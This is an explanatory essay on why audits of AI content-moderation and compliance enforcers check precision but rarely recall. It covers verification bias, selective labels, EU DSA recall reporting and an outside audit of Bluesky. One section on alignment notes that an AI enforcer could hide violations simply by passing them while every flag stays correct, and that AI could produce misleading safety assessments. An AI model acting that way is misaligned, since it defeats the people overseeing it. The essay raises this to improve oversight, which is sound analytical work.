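# Auditing precision but not recall when AI systems enforce rules and standards

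## What do precision and recall measure, and which of them does a check of flags reveal?

Automated rule enforcement is the use of an AI system to decide whether an item, such as a post, a payment, a document or a piece of code, breaks a rule. The AI system, with any fixed rules around it, is the enforcer. It either flags each item as a violation or passes it. It can wrongly flag an item that breaks no rule, and it can pass a real violation, which is a miss. Organisations often have people check the flags, but much less often have anyone check the items the enforcer passed. They may therefore know how many of its flags are wrong but not how many violations it misses, or whether it misses more of them for some people than for others.

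The best-documented use is content moderation, in which a social media platform runs an enforcer over users' posts to find hate speech, pornography or fraud. In compliance review, a bank or law firm searches transactions or documents for those that a law or court order covers. Employers also enforce their own policies this way, such as those on expense claims or handling confidential data. The rules differ a good deal between these settings, but errors are calculated the same way.

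Suppose a reviewer at a platform reads 200 of the posts that the enforcer has flagged as hate speech and agrees with 190 of the flags. She has good evidence that about 95% of the flags are right, but she has learned nothing about the unflagged posts, because she has not seen any of them. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, examines this arrangement, in which a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) picks out likely violations and people review only those.

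### The two-by-two table

Every measure of an enforcer's errors comes from a table that compares its verdicts with the truth. Suppose an enforcer reviews 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 are violations. It flags 6,000 items, 5,700 of them correctly.

| | Violation | Not a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,700 (correct flags) | 300 (wrongful flags) | 6,000 |
| Passed | 4,300 (misses) | 989,700 (correct passes) | 994,000 |
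| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The measures are all ratios of numbers in this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 5,700 out of 6,000, or 95%.
- Recall, also called the catch rate, is the share of all real violations that the enforcer flagged: 5,700 out of 10,000, or 57%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall, the share of real violations that the enforcer passed: 4,300 out of 10,000, or 43%.
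- The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are in fact violations: 4,300 out of 994,000, or about 0.43%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are violations: 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 5,700 plus 989,700 out of 1,000,000, or 99.54%.

Medical writers use the same table for screening tests, with other names. Their "sensitivity" is recall and their "positive predictive value" is precision.

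Platforms may compute prevalence over views instead of items, so that a violating post with a million views counts far more than one that nobody opened. The figure also depends on whether it includes the items that the enforcer flagged. If a platform removes everything it flags and then samples what is still visible, the share of violations in that sample is the false omission rate, not the prevalence in the table.

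The columns of the table stand for the truth, but in practice someone has to decide what the truth is. This careful human verdict is the reference judgment, and it can be wrong. Doctors used to call the equivalent test a "gold standard". According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, they increasingly say "reference standard", because of doubts about whether such tests are as authoritative as the older name implies. There is even more doubt when the rules are about speech. In CivilComments, a public dataset of comments from news sites, at least ten people rated each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if half of them called it toxic. With a stricter cut-off, fewer comments would count as toxic, and the same enforcer would have different precision and recall.

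### Why accuracy looks excellent when violations are rare

This enforcer's accuracy is 99.54%, even though it missed 4,300 of 10,000 violations. Its accuracy is high because innocent items outnumber violations by 99 to 1, and nearly all of its correct verdicts are passes of innocent items. An enforcer that flagged nothing would be right about all 990,000 innocent items and score 99.00%. The enforcer that caught 57% of violations therefore scores only about half a percentage point higher than one that caught none.

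People who build search engines encountered this problem long ago. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, part of a 2008 textbook, points out that normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to any given query, so a search engine tuned for accuracy could score well by returning nothing.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over the 1.7 million comments in their part of CivilComments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%. Its precision was 58%, so 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic. Its recall was 33%, so it missed about two-thirds of the toxic comments.

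The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the title of Wei and colleagues' paper refers to, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but does not say how to calculate them. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, partly because the two kinds of error harm different people. A wrongful flag interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, while a miss leaves illegal or discriminatory material in view. Nobody can tell from a single combined figure whether a platform is removing too much or too little. The same objection applies to the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, and nobody can calculate it without first knowing recall.

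### The same precision with a third of the recall

Suppose a second enforcer, B, checks the same million items as the original enforcer, A. B flags only 2,000 of them, and 1,900 of those flags are correct.

| | Enforcer A | Enforcer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 5,700 | 1,900 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Misses | 4,300 | 8,100 |
| Recall | 57% | 19% |
| False omission rate | 0.43% | 0.81% |
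| Accuracy | 99.54% | 99.18% |

A reviewer who reads 200 flags from each enforcer will find about ten wrongful ones in each set. If she read every flag, she would learn that the two enforcers have equal precision, but she still would not learn that B lets through nearly twice as many violations as A.

The formulas show why. Write TP for the number of correct flags (true positives), FP for wrongful flags (false positives) and FN for misses (false negatives). Then:

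Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Only the formula for recall includes the number of misses, and misses are by definition among the passed items. Suppose A's flags stay the same, with 5,700 correct and 300 wrongful, while the number of misses varies. Recall is 100% with no misses, 57% with 4,300, and 10% with 51,300. The flags are identical in all three cases, so a reviewer who checks only the flags can't tell which case she is in.

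She can compare the two enforcers' recall from flags alone. A and B checked the same items, so the number of violations was the same for both. A has 5,700 confirmed flags and B has 1,900, so A's recall is three times B's. But she can't tell how high either recall is, because 90% and 30% would give that ratio, and so would 3% and 1%.

The comparison also fails when the items differ, as they do from month to month. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute notes that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024. The count alone can't show whether users posted more violating material, Meta's systems got better at finding it, or the systems started to block innocent posts. Davy distinguishes such "operational" metrics, which tally what a system did, from "evaluation" metrics, which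 require a human to judge whether the system was right. Precision and recall are both evaluation metrics. People can measure precision by judging a sample of the flags, but to measure recall they must also judge items that the enforcer passed.

Medical screening has the same gap. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone*, a systematic review of tests for a rare inherited disease, could not calculate sensitivity for the studies of screening in practice, because they had not followed up the people who screened negative. An enforcer's precision and recall can differ widely. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) puts that social network's moderation at 84% precision and 22% recall.

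Even a well-built enforcer can perform like B. Many enforcers score each item by how likely it is to be a violation, then flag the items that score above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the enforcer. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, because only the clearest cases remain, and it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. In the *NaijaHate* experiments, flagging the top-scoring 1% of tweets for human review caught 60% of the hateful ones. To catch 76%, reviewers would have had to read 10% of all tweets. A moderation team that raised its threshold to save work would thus lose recall, while a check of its flags would show steady or improved precision.

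High precision with low recall is sometimes what people want. The Stanford NLP Group contrasts ordinary web users, who want good results on the first page and do not care about the rest, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will accept many irrelevant documents in order to find nearly all the relevant ones. An organisation that enforces a rule may reasonably favour either precision or recall, depending on how much harm a wrongful flag and a miss each cause, but it cannot make that choice knowingly if it has measured only precision.

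### Miss rate and false omission rate

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the number of misses as the numerator. The miss rate is misses divided by violations, and the false omission rate is misses divided by passed items. Enforcer A has 4,300 misses, so its miss rate is 43% and its false omission rate is 0.43%.

The digits match because prevalence in the example is 1%. When an enforcer flags only a small share of items, its false omission rate is close to the miss rate multiplied by the prevalence:

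False omission rate ≈ miss rate × prevalence

When violations are rare, the false omission rate (the share of unflagged items that break the rules) is low even if the enforcer is poor. If 1% of all items break the rules, an enforcer that flags nothing has a miss rate of 100% but a false omission rate of only 1%. A report to a manager that "only 1% of the items we let through break the rules" could therefore describe an enforcer that catches nothing.

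The term "false negative rate" adds to the confusion because it is used in two ways. Statisticians normally use it for the miss rate. Wei and colleagues, in explaining how to estimate recall, use it for the share of content left visible that breaks the rules, which is the false omission rate. By their definition, the keyword filter has a false negative rate of 4.1%, although it missed about two thirds of the toxic comments. Their calculations are sound, since they go on to convert the figure into recall, but a reader who saw only the 4.1% could easily mistake it for the share of toxic comments that got through.

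A United States court seems to have made a mistake of this kind in 2013, in litigation over Biomet hip implants. The defendant had used search terms to narrow the documents it would review for relevance. Sampling of the excluded documents indicated that between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were relevant, and the judge concluded that further review would turn up a "comparatively modest number". The guidelines to the *Model Protocol of ESI*, which the Future Society and IEEE produced for lawyers who search electronic documents, convert those percentages into counts. The excluded pile held between 85,800 and 207,480 relevant documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents in total. If the true numbers lay in the middle of those ranges, the search terms had missed about 39% of the relevant documents. The guidelines suggest that the judge went wrong because the defendant's memo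 reported the effect of the exclusion only in percentages.

For the same reason, the guidelines advise against a fixed limit on the false omission rate, such as 1%. A count of misses is not enough by itself either. In the guidelines' example, search terms that miss 1,000 relevant documents perform reasonably well if they capture 10,000 others (91% recall), but poorly if they capture only 2,000 (67% recall).

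## Why do people check the flags and not the passes?

Platforms that measure the quality of their moderation usually measure precision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes the usual method, in which experts audit a random sample of enforcement decisions and the platform reports the share that were right. All three authors work at Meta. They write that automated systems now decide nearly every item, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide them. Those people could sample passes as well as removals, but they seldom do, and some of their reasons are better than others.

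### Checking a pass can mean repeating the whole review

When an enforcer flags something, the reviewer knows which item to look at, and often which passage and which rule. Review tools increasingly give reasons for the flag too. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, platforms use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to explain moderation decisions by citing the policy and to summarise the evidence for human reviewers. A pass normally comes with no explanation, so to check it the reviewer has to redo the enforcer's task and look for any violation of any rule.

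The explanations make flags quicker to check, but they can mislead. The Google researchers cite evidence that human moderators accept wrong explanations more often when the text is fluent. A reviewer who reads the enforcer's explanation before judging the flag herself may therefore overestimate the enforcer's precision.

For short posts, a single pass is usually as easy to judge as a single flag. A reviewer can read a two-line comment in a few seconds and apply the same rules whether or not the enforcer flagged it. Sarcasm and coded insults are exceptions, because she may not recognise them unless something draws her attention.

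The objection fails for long items. Suppose an enforcer checks supplier contracts against a company's data protection rules. If it flags clause 14 of an 80-page contract, a lawyer can check the flag by reading that clause and the definitions it relies on. She has to read all 80 pages to confirm a pass. Passes are even harder to confirm in software. A programmer can often confirm a reported security flaw by triggering it, but no single test will show that a large codebase has no flaws. He may also read a passed file carefully and still miss a flaw, in which case the reference judgment is wrong too.

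### Most passes are right, so most checks find nothing

For short posts, the larger obstacle is that misses are rare among the passes. Enforcer A in the running example passed 994,000 items, of which 4,300 were misses, so a reviewer who picks passes at random will read about 230 for each miss she finds. Among the flags, one in 20 is wrongful. At 30 seconds a post, she needs about ten minutes to find a wrongful flag and nearly two hours to find a miss.

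Checking passes can look pointless because misses are rare among them. A reviewer who reads 200 passes will find fewer than one miss on average, and about two times in five she will find none. She might well conclude that there are none to find, even though the enforcer is missing 43% of all violations.

Finding a missed breach takes the most time when items are long and breaches are rare, because the two effects multiply. If a lawyer takes two hours to read a contract, and one in 100 passed contracts breaks the rules, she will need about 200 hours to find each miss.

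The rarity of misses does not fully explain why large platforms neglect their passes, because they can estimate the number of misses from a sample. One person could read 10,000 short posts in about two working weeks and would find around 43 misses, which is enough for a useful estimate. A company that already pays experts to audit removals can afford that, so cost is a weak excuse for not checking short posts, though it is a fair one for contracts and code.

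### Wrongful flags produce complaints

When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author usually notices and has a reason to object. The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union six months to do so. When a system misses a violation, often nobody has the same reason to complain. An employee who has padded an expense claim will not report it, and members of a closed group that shares illegal material are unlikely to report the group because they chose to join it.

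Some misses have victims who speak up, such as people who report harassment aimed at them or cardholders who notice payments they did not make. An organisation will hear much more about these misses than about others, which is why Agarwal and colleagues call user feedback "severely selective" and use it only to set a minimum for the number of errors.

Lawmakers have also concentrated on individual decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) observes that regulators worried about algorithms often require or encourage a "human in the loop", which it defines as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. More than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement. A person in that position can reverse a wrongful removal but cannot work out recall, because recall depends on all the decisions together, and no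 organisation will assign someone to each of 994,000 passes. Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just inserting a person into it.

### Reviewers' records come mostly from flags

Moderation and compliance teams tend to organise their work around a queue of flags. The software shows reviewers the next flag, and managers hire enough reviewers to keep the queue short. Reviewers don't see a random sample of passed items unless someone arranges it.

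Reviewers' verdicts on the queue also become the organisation's record of past violations, which engineers use to evaluate and retrain the enforcer. Both uses can go badly wrong if nearly all the verdicts are about flags. Statisticians call the problem in evaluation verification bias. A closely related problem, called selective labels, affects both evaluation and training.

### Verification bias

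Verification bias arises when a test's result determines whose true condition gets checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers therefore have little information about cancer in men below the threshold, and any cancers the test misses are in those men.

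The running example shows the effect. Reviewers check all 6,000 of enforcer A's flags and a random 1% of its passes (9,940 items). They find 5,700 violations among the flags and about 43 among the passes. If they pool these results, they have 5,743 known violations, of which the enforcer flagged 5,700, so they report a recall of 99% when the true figure is 57%.

They went wrong by checking every flag but only one pass in 100. Each miss they found represents about 100 misses, so they should have estimated 4,300 misses, which brings recall back to 57%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction of this kind in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that their method uses the proportion of people with the disease among those whom doctors verified to calculate the expected number among the rest.

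The correction works only if the checked passes resemble the unchecked ones. Suppose the 9,940 passes were posts that users had reported, and 994 of them were violations. Multiplying by 100 would give 99,400 misses, nearly ten times the total number of violations. The reviewers also need to find enough misses. In a sample of only 994 random passes they would expect about four, but by chance they might find two or seven, which would make their estimate of recall 74% or 45%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* likewise shows through simulations that the Begg and Greenes method is unreliable when there are few false negatives.

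Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Sometimes researchers check negative results by a weaker method. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). Of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of an embolism. An organisation does much the same when it counts a pass as correct because nobody has complained. This method has some value when a miss has noticeable effects, as a missed embolism often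 does, but almost none for padded expense claims, which can easily go unnoticed.

### Selective labels

A 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels" to cases where a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. The standard example is bail. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, researchers can see whether a defendant failed to appear in court only if a judge released that defendant. The judge may also have known things that are missing from the data, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) emphasises, so released defendants may differ from detained ones in ways that researchers cannot adjust for.

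In rule enforcement, the passed items are the ones missing labels. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 violations in the running example contain well-known slurs and the other 4,000 use coded phrases. Enforcer A catches 5,600 of the violations with slurs but only 100 of those with coded phrases. Coded phrases therefore account for 40% of the violations but under 2% of the confirmed flags.

Engineers now train and test a replacement on those confirmed flags. The replacement catches every slur but no coded phrases. It finds 5,600 of the 5,700 known violations in the test, an apparent recall of 98%, but its recall over all violations is 60%. The engineers have no reason to look for coded phrases, because so few appear in their records that hardly anyone seems to use them.

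There is some experimental evidence for the harm to training. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) ran simulations based on the problem facing child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if staff decide to take a case further. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when trained only on the cases staff had taken further.

Statistical adjustments often can't correct for reviewing only the flags. Many assume that every case had some chance of entering the labelled data, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable. If an enforcer always passes a certain coded phrase and reviewers see only flags, the labelled data contain no examples of that phrase to weight more heavily.

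Bail researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but moderators can read a passed post if the platform has kept it. These posts lack labels only because no one has reviewed them.

### Can people trust AI work if they can judge its outputs?

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have asked which work people can safely hand over to AI. One answer is work whose output people can judge without trusting the system that produced it. Rule enforcement seems to qualify, because anyone who knows the rule can read a flagged item and tell whether the flag is right.

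The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in most detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, one can assess a physics textbook by reading it and testing its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and its peer review. Carlsmith thinks that some alignment research is unusually hard to evaluate by its output. He is generally less worried about evaluation in other safety work, such as cybersecurity and developing mechanisms on computer chips to monitor how people use them. *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in his series, suggests that AI could help develop better technologies for monitoring and enforcement.

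*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues more generally that tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, while tasks that are hard to verify need either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. A climate study, *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), applies similar reasoning to a task very close to rule enforcement. The researchers had an AI system screen thousands of records for studies that reported a particular climate quantity or gave enough information to derive it. They considered this suitable for AI because the criterion was clear and people could evaluate the results, which they did with targeted audits.

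Carlsmith's examples concern tools that engineers would build and test, so applying his argument to an enforcer's daily verdicts goes a step beyond them. A mathematician can check every line of a proof, but an enforcer's output includes its passes as well as its flags, and someone who reads all of enforcer A's flags has examined only 0.6% of its output. A clear criterion makes each verdict easy to judge, at least for short items, but only if someone reads it. In the climate example, researchers can discover a wrongly excluded study only by opening excluded records.

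Carlsmith points out that an output may not be enough to judge it by. An employer who reviews an employee's code might catch innocent mistakes but miss deliberately hidden bugs, so the employer also needs evidence about the employee's intentions. An AI enforcer needs even less skill to hide a violation, because it only has to pass the item, and all of its flags can still be correct.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more pessimistic about outputs that people do examine. They are concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing such tasks could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Some rules are fuzzy in this sense, including many about hate speech. If reviewers and the enforcer misread a rule in the same way,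 reading the passes will not expose the error. When the rule is clear and the items are short, though, people could judge the passes well if they looked at them.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta is replacing much of its human review with language models, a change separate from its January 2025 revision of content policy. The models took over roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The *Financial Times* expects the change to save the company billions a year, and external contractors are already losing their jobs. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says that in tests since March the models have made 13% fewer errors and caught 10% more violations than human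 reviewers.

Neither figure gives the models' recall, since 10% more could mean a rise from 50% to 55% or from 20% to 22%. If Meta drew the test items from its review queues, the figures also leave out any violation that never reached a queue. The 13% is even harder to interpret because it may combine wrongful removals with misses.

The 10% is still evidence about misses. If people and models judged the same items and the reference judgments were sound, then the models missed fewer violations in that test than people did. The same may not hold for every kind of content. The Google survey that Help Net Security summarises found that language models trained to follow instructions tend to label too little content as abusive, while those trained further on human feedback tend to label too much.

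Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers mostly saw posts that an older enforcer had flagged or a user had reported, the new system could also have the selective-labels problem. Violations that neither the enforcer nor users caught would be missing from the training data. Having fewer human reviewers also leaves fewer people to notice such violations, unless Meta assigns some reviewers to read passed posts.

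The employees mainly criticize wrongful removals. One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove harmless content or quietly reduce its reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. Wrongful removals may be where the models do worst, but they are also the errors that employees are most likely to hear about, because users complain about them. An employee who suspected that the models were missing more violations than before would need a sample of passed posts to show it.

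## What do published figures and outside audits show about misses?

Facebook commissioned independent experts to review its transparency reports, and in 2019 they asked the company to publish its precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used the figures internally. More than six years later, Davy noted that Facebook still had not published them and that other companies rarely do.

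European Union rules now require the largest platforms to report recall, and the first figures came out in February 2026. Outside researchers have also measured misses on Bluesky and Twitter, where they could sample posts themselves.

### What European law asks for

The Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy," so Wei and colleagues feared that each platform would choose the measure that made it look best. They argue for precision and recall partly by pointing to the EU's AI Act, which also uses the word without defining it. A footnote in the expert guidelines that inspired that law says accuracy may not be the best metric for every use and mentions false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators can interpret the word to suit the application.

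An early draft of the reporting templates included only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The European Commission's final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), includes accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the figures separately for each official EU language.

The regulation requires all three measures "for automatically removed content". A platform can calculate precision by checking a sample of what it removed. But removed content contains no misses, so the wording, read literally, would give every platform a recall of 100%. To calculate a meaningful recall figure, a platform must also count violations that its systems did not remove, and the regulation does not specify how to find them.

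Reported recall can depend heavily on which violations a platform counts. Enforcer A in the running example caught 5,700 of 10,000 violations, so its recall is 57%. Suppose the platform counts only the violations that it eventually removed. Human moderators removed 300 of A's 4,300 misses after users reported them. The platform has then removed 6,000 violations, 5,700 of them automatically, and it reports a recall of 95%. The other 4,000 violations are still online but are left out of the calculation, so the platform would report 95% even if there were 400,000 of them.

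Platforms must describe how they calculated their indicators and what data they used, in a text field of at most 5,000 characters. The regulation suggests the miss rate and the false omission rate as extra indicators. Davy writes that the regulation "did not touch on metric definitions". That is a little harsh, since it names precision and recall, but he is right that it lets platforms decide how to calculate them. He also objects that the requirement covers only automated systems. A platform therefore need not report what share of violations it caught overall, including through human review.

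### The first recall figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The reports cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, and the last is an inference from them.

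| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
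| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

At face value, X's systems catch nearly every violation, Facebook's catch about half, and YouTube's catch fewer than two in a thousand outside advertising. But the platforms almost certainly measured different things, as the last column suggests. If a platform calculated its accuracy, precision and recall from the same items, anyone can work out what share of those items were violations:

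Share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

TikTok had 0.062 misses and 0.023 wrongful flags per violation, for a total of 0.085 errors per violation. Its accuracy leaves an error rate of 0.082 per item. Dividing 0.082 by 0.085 gives the share of items that were violations, about 96%.

An ordinary sample of TikTok videos would not contain 96% violations, so the items probably came from content that TikTok had already removed or reviewed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* supports this. It reports TikTok's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision, so its "recall" seems to be the share of known violations that it handled automatically. If so, TikTok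 could raise its recall by dismissing its human moderators, because they would no longer find violations that its systems had missed.

When a platform tests recall on violations taken from its own removals and review queues, it leaves out the ones nobody noticed. This verification bias inflates measured recall. A high share of violations among the tested items does not by itself distort recall, because recall is calculated only from the violations.

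The pattern in the table fits this explanation. X, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube's advertising business all report recall above 90%, and violations seem to have made up more than half of the items for each. Recall is below 90% for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube's user content, where the implied share of violations is much closer to that of an ordinary sample. Facebook's enforcement, with 52% recall, could therefore be as good as TikTok's, or better. The implied shares are rough, though, because some platforms rounded their figures and any of them may have combined results from several systems.

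Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all come from the same items, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding.

YouTube's figures for user content are the strangest. At those rates, its automated systems would catch 16 of about 10,800 violations in a million items. A system that removed nothing would have the same accuracy, 98.92%. The number caught may be so low because YouTube counted only removals in which no person took part. Its systems might then detect many more violations and pass them to people for a decision. Trujillo and colleagues do not settle the matter, but they say the contrast with advertising raises questions about how to interpret the figures.

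They also found that platforms are inconsistent about what they call automated. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms must file a statement about each moderation action. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet classified none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. The totals can also differ. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database has about 170,000. A recall figure for automated removals means little if the platform is inconsistent about which removals it counts as automated.

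An overall figure can also hide poor recall in particular languages. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, also reviewed the eight platforms' reports in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026) and concluded that platforms give the EU's languages unequal priority.

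When the first reports came out, the European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, but they cannot compare recall in the same way. Following one platform's recall over time will not be simple either. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round of reports from August 2026, by YouTube, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Pinterest among others. If a platform reports higher recall in the second round, its systems may have improved, or it may have changed how it selects the violations used to measure recall.

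### Prevalence is low, but recall may be too

Some platforms had already published a different measure, prevalence, which takes misses into account. In 2024 Wei and colleagues knew of three companies that reported it: Facebook, YouTube and Snap, which runs Snapchat. Facebook samples content that users have seen, and people judge how much of it should not have been there. YouTube and Snap publish a "violative view rate", the share of views that went to content that broke the rules. Snap's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2024 put its rate at 0.01%, or one view in 10,000. The 2024 regulation now calls for platforms to report a measure of this kind, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or prohibited content.

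A platform that samples what users see checks some of the posts its enforcer passed, while an audit of flags alone checks none. The resulting violative view rate still does not measure recall. Two platforms could each have a rate of 0.01% even if one has few violations and misses most of them, while the other has many and catches nearly all of them. The rate can also fall because a recommendation system shows violating posts to fewer people, even if the enforcer misses as many posts as before.

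Wei and colleagues point out that anyone who also knows the number of removals can calculate recall from prevalence. Recall is the number of violations the platform acted on divided by the total number of violations, which is the amount of content multiplied by the prevalence of violations. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already do this calculation internally.

Readers usually can't calculate recall from published figures, because platforms count removals in items and prevalence in views. To calculate recall in views, a platform would need to know how many people would have watched the removed videos if they had stayed up, and it can only guess that number. The regulation asks platforms to estimate, where applicable, how many views violating content gets before they act on it. Those estimates help measure the harm done before removal, but they don't show how much harm removal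 prevented.

Companies may know much more than they publish. Davy cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers, a figure it never intended to release. He compares misses to the "dark figure" of unreported crime, which criminologists have to estimate through surveys of victims. Platforms are much better placed to estimate misses, because they hold a record of everything on their services and can have people judge a sample.

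### An outside audit of Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely draw such a sample, but they can on Bluesky, which publishes live streams of all its public posts and of the labels its moderation service attaches to them, such as "porn", "threat" or "rude". Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides a labelled post, puts a warning on it or just displays the label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* used 1,000 labelled posts to measure precision and 1,000 random posts from the whole of 2025 to measure recall. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policies, agreeing on 91% of them, and a third settled disagreements.

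The researchers considered 83.7% of the labelled posts in their sample harmful. But they had drawn equal numbers of posts from nine categories, so this figure gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. They agreed with every "porn" label in the sample but only about half of the "rude" labels, and Bluesky applied "porn" more than 30 times as often as "rude". If each category is weighted by how often Bluesky used it, precision is about 95%.

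The auditors found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the estimate is imprecise, and the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 42.3%. Even at the upper end, Bluesky would be missing more than half of the harmful posts.

The average combines results from two very different systems. Software applies the labels for pornography, other sexual content, nudity, graphic media and self-harm, usually within seconds. People apply the labels for threats, rudeness and intolerance, typically after a week or more, and they mostly look at posts that someone has reported. Ten of the 27 harmful posts belonged to the automated categories, and Bluesky caught six of those ten and none of the other 17. Recall is therefore 60% for the automated categories (confidence interval 26.2% to 87.8%) and zero for the manual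 ones (confidence interval zero to 19.5%). Under the EU's rules, Bluesky could arguably report either 60% or 22% as the recall of its automated systems, depending on whether it counted violations that those systems do not look for.

The confidence intervals account only for sampling error. The researchers also read each post in isolation, which makes replies harder to judge because, without the conversation, a reader can mistake a joke between friends for an insult or miss a threat. They agreed with Bluesky's labels on 91% of original posts but only 72% of replies. They also could not recover some posts that had disappeared before they collected the data. If Bluesky had acted on those posts, its true recall would be higher than the estimate.

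To find out why the automated system misses posts, the researchers needed more examples than the four misses in the random sample. For each of 336 labelled image posts, they searched 40 million other posts for the most similar unlabelled one. They ran these unlabelled posts through a copy of Bluesky's moderation software, in which a commercial classifier called Hive scores each image for about a hundred visual concepts and fixed rules turn some of those scores into labels. The copy is not exact, since Bluesky published its rules in 2024 and may have changed them, but it flagged 93% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled.

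The copy flagged 47 of the 336 unlabelled posts. Among the other 289, the researchers identified 36 as harmful, and they found two causes:

- In 22 posts, Hive gave a relevant concept a fairly high score that fell short of the threshold in Bluesky's rules. The self-harm rule, for example, requires a score of at least 0.96.
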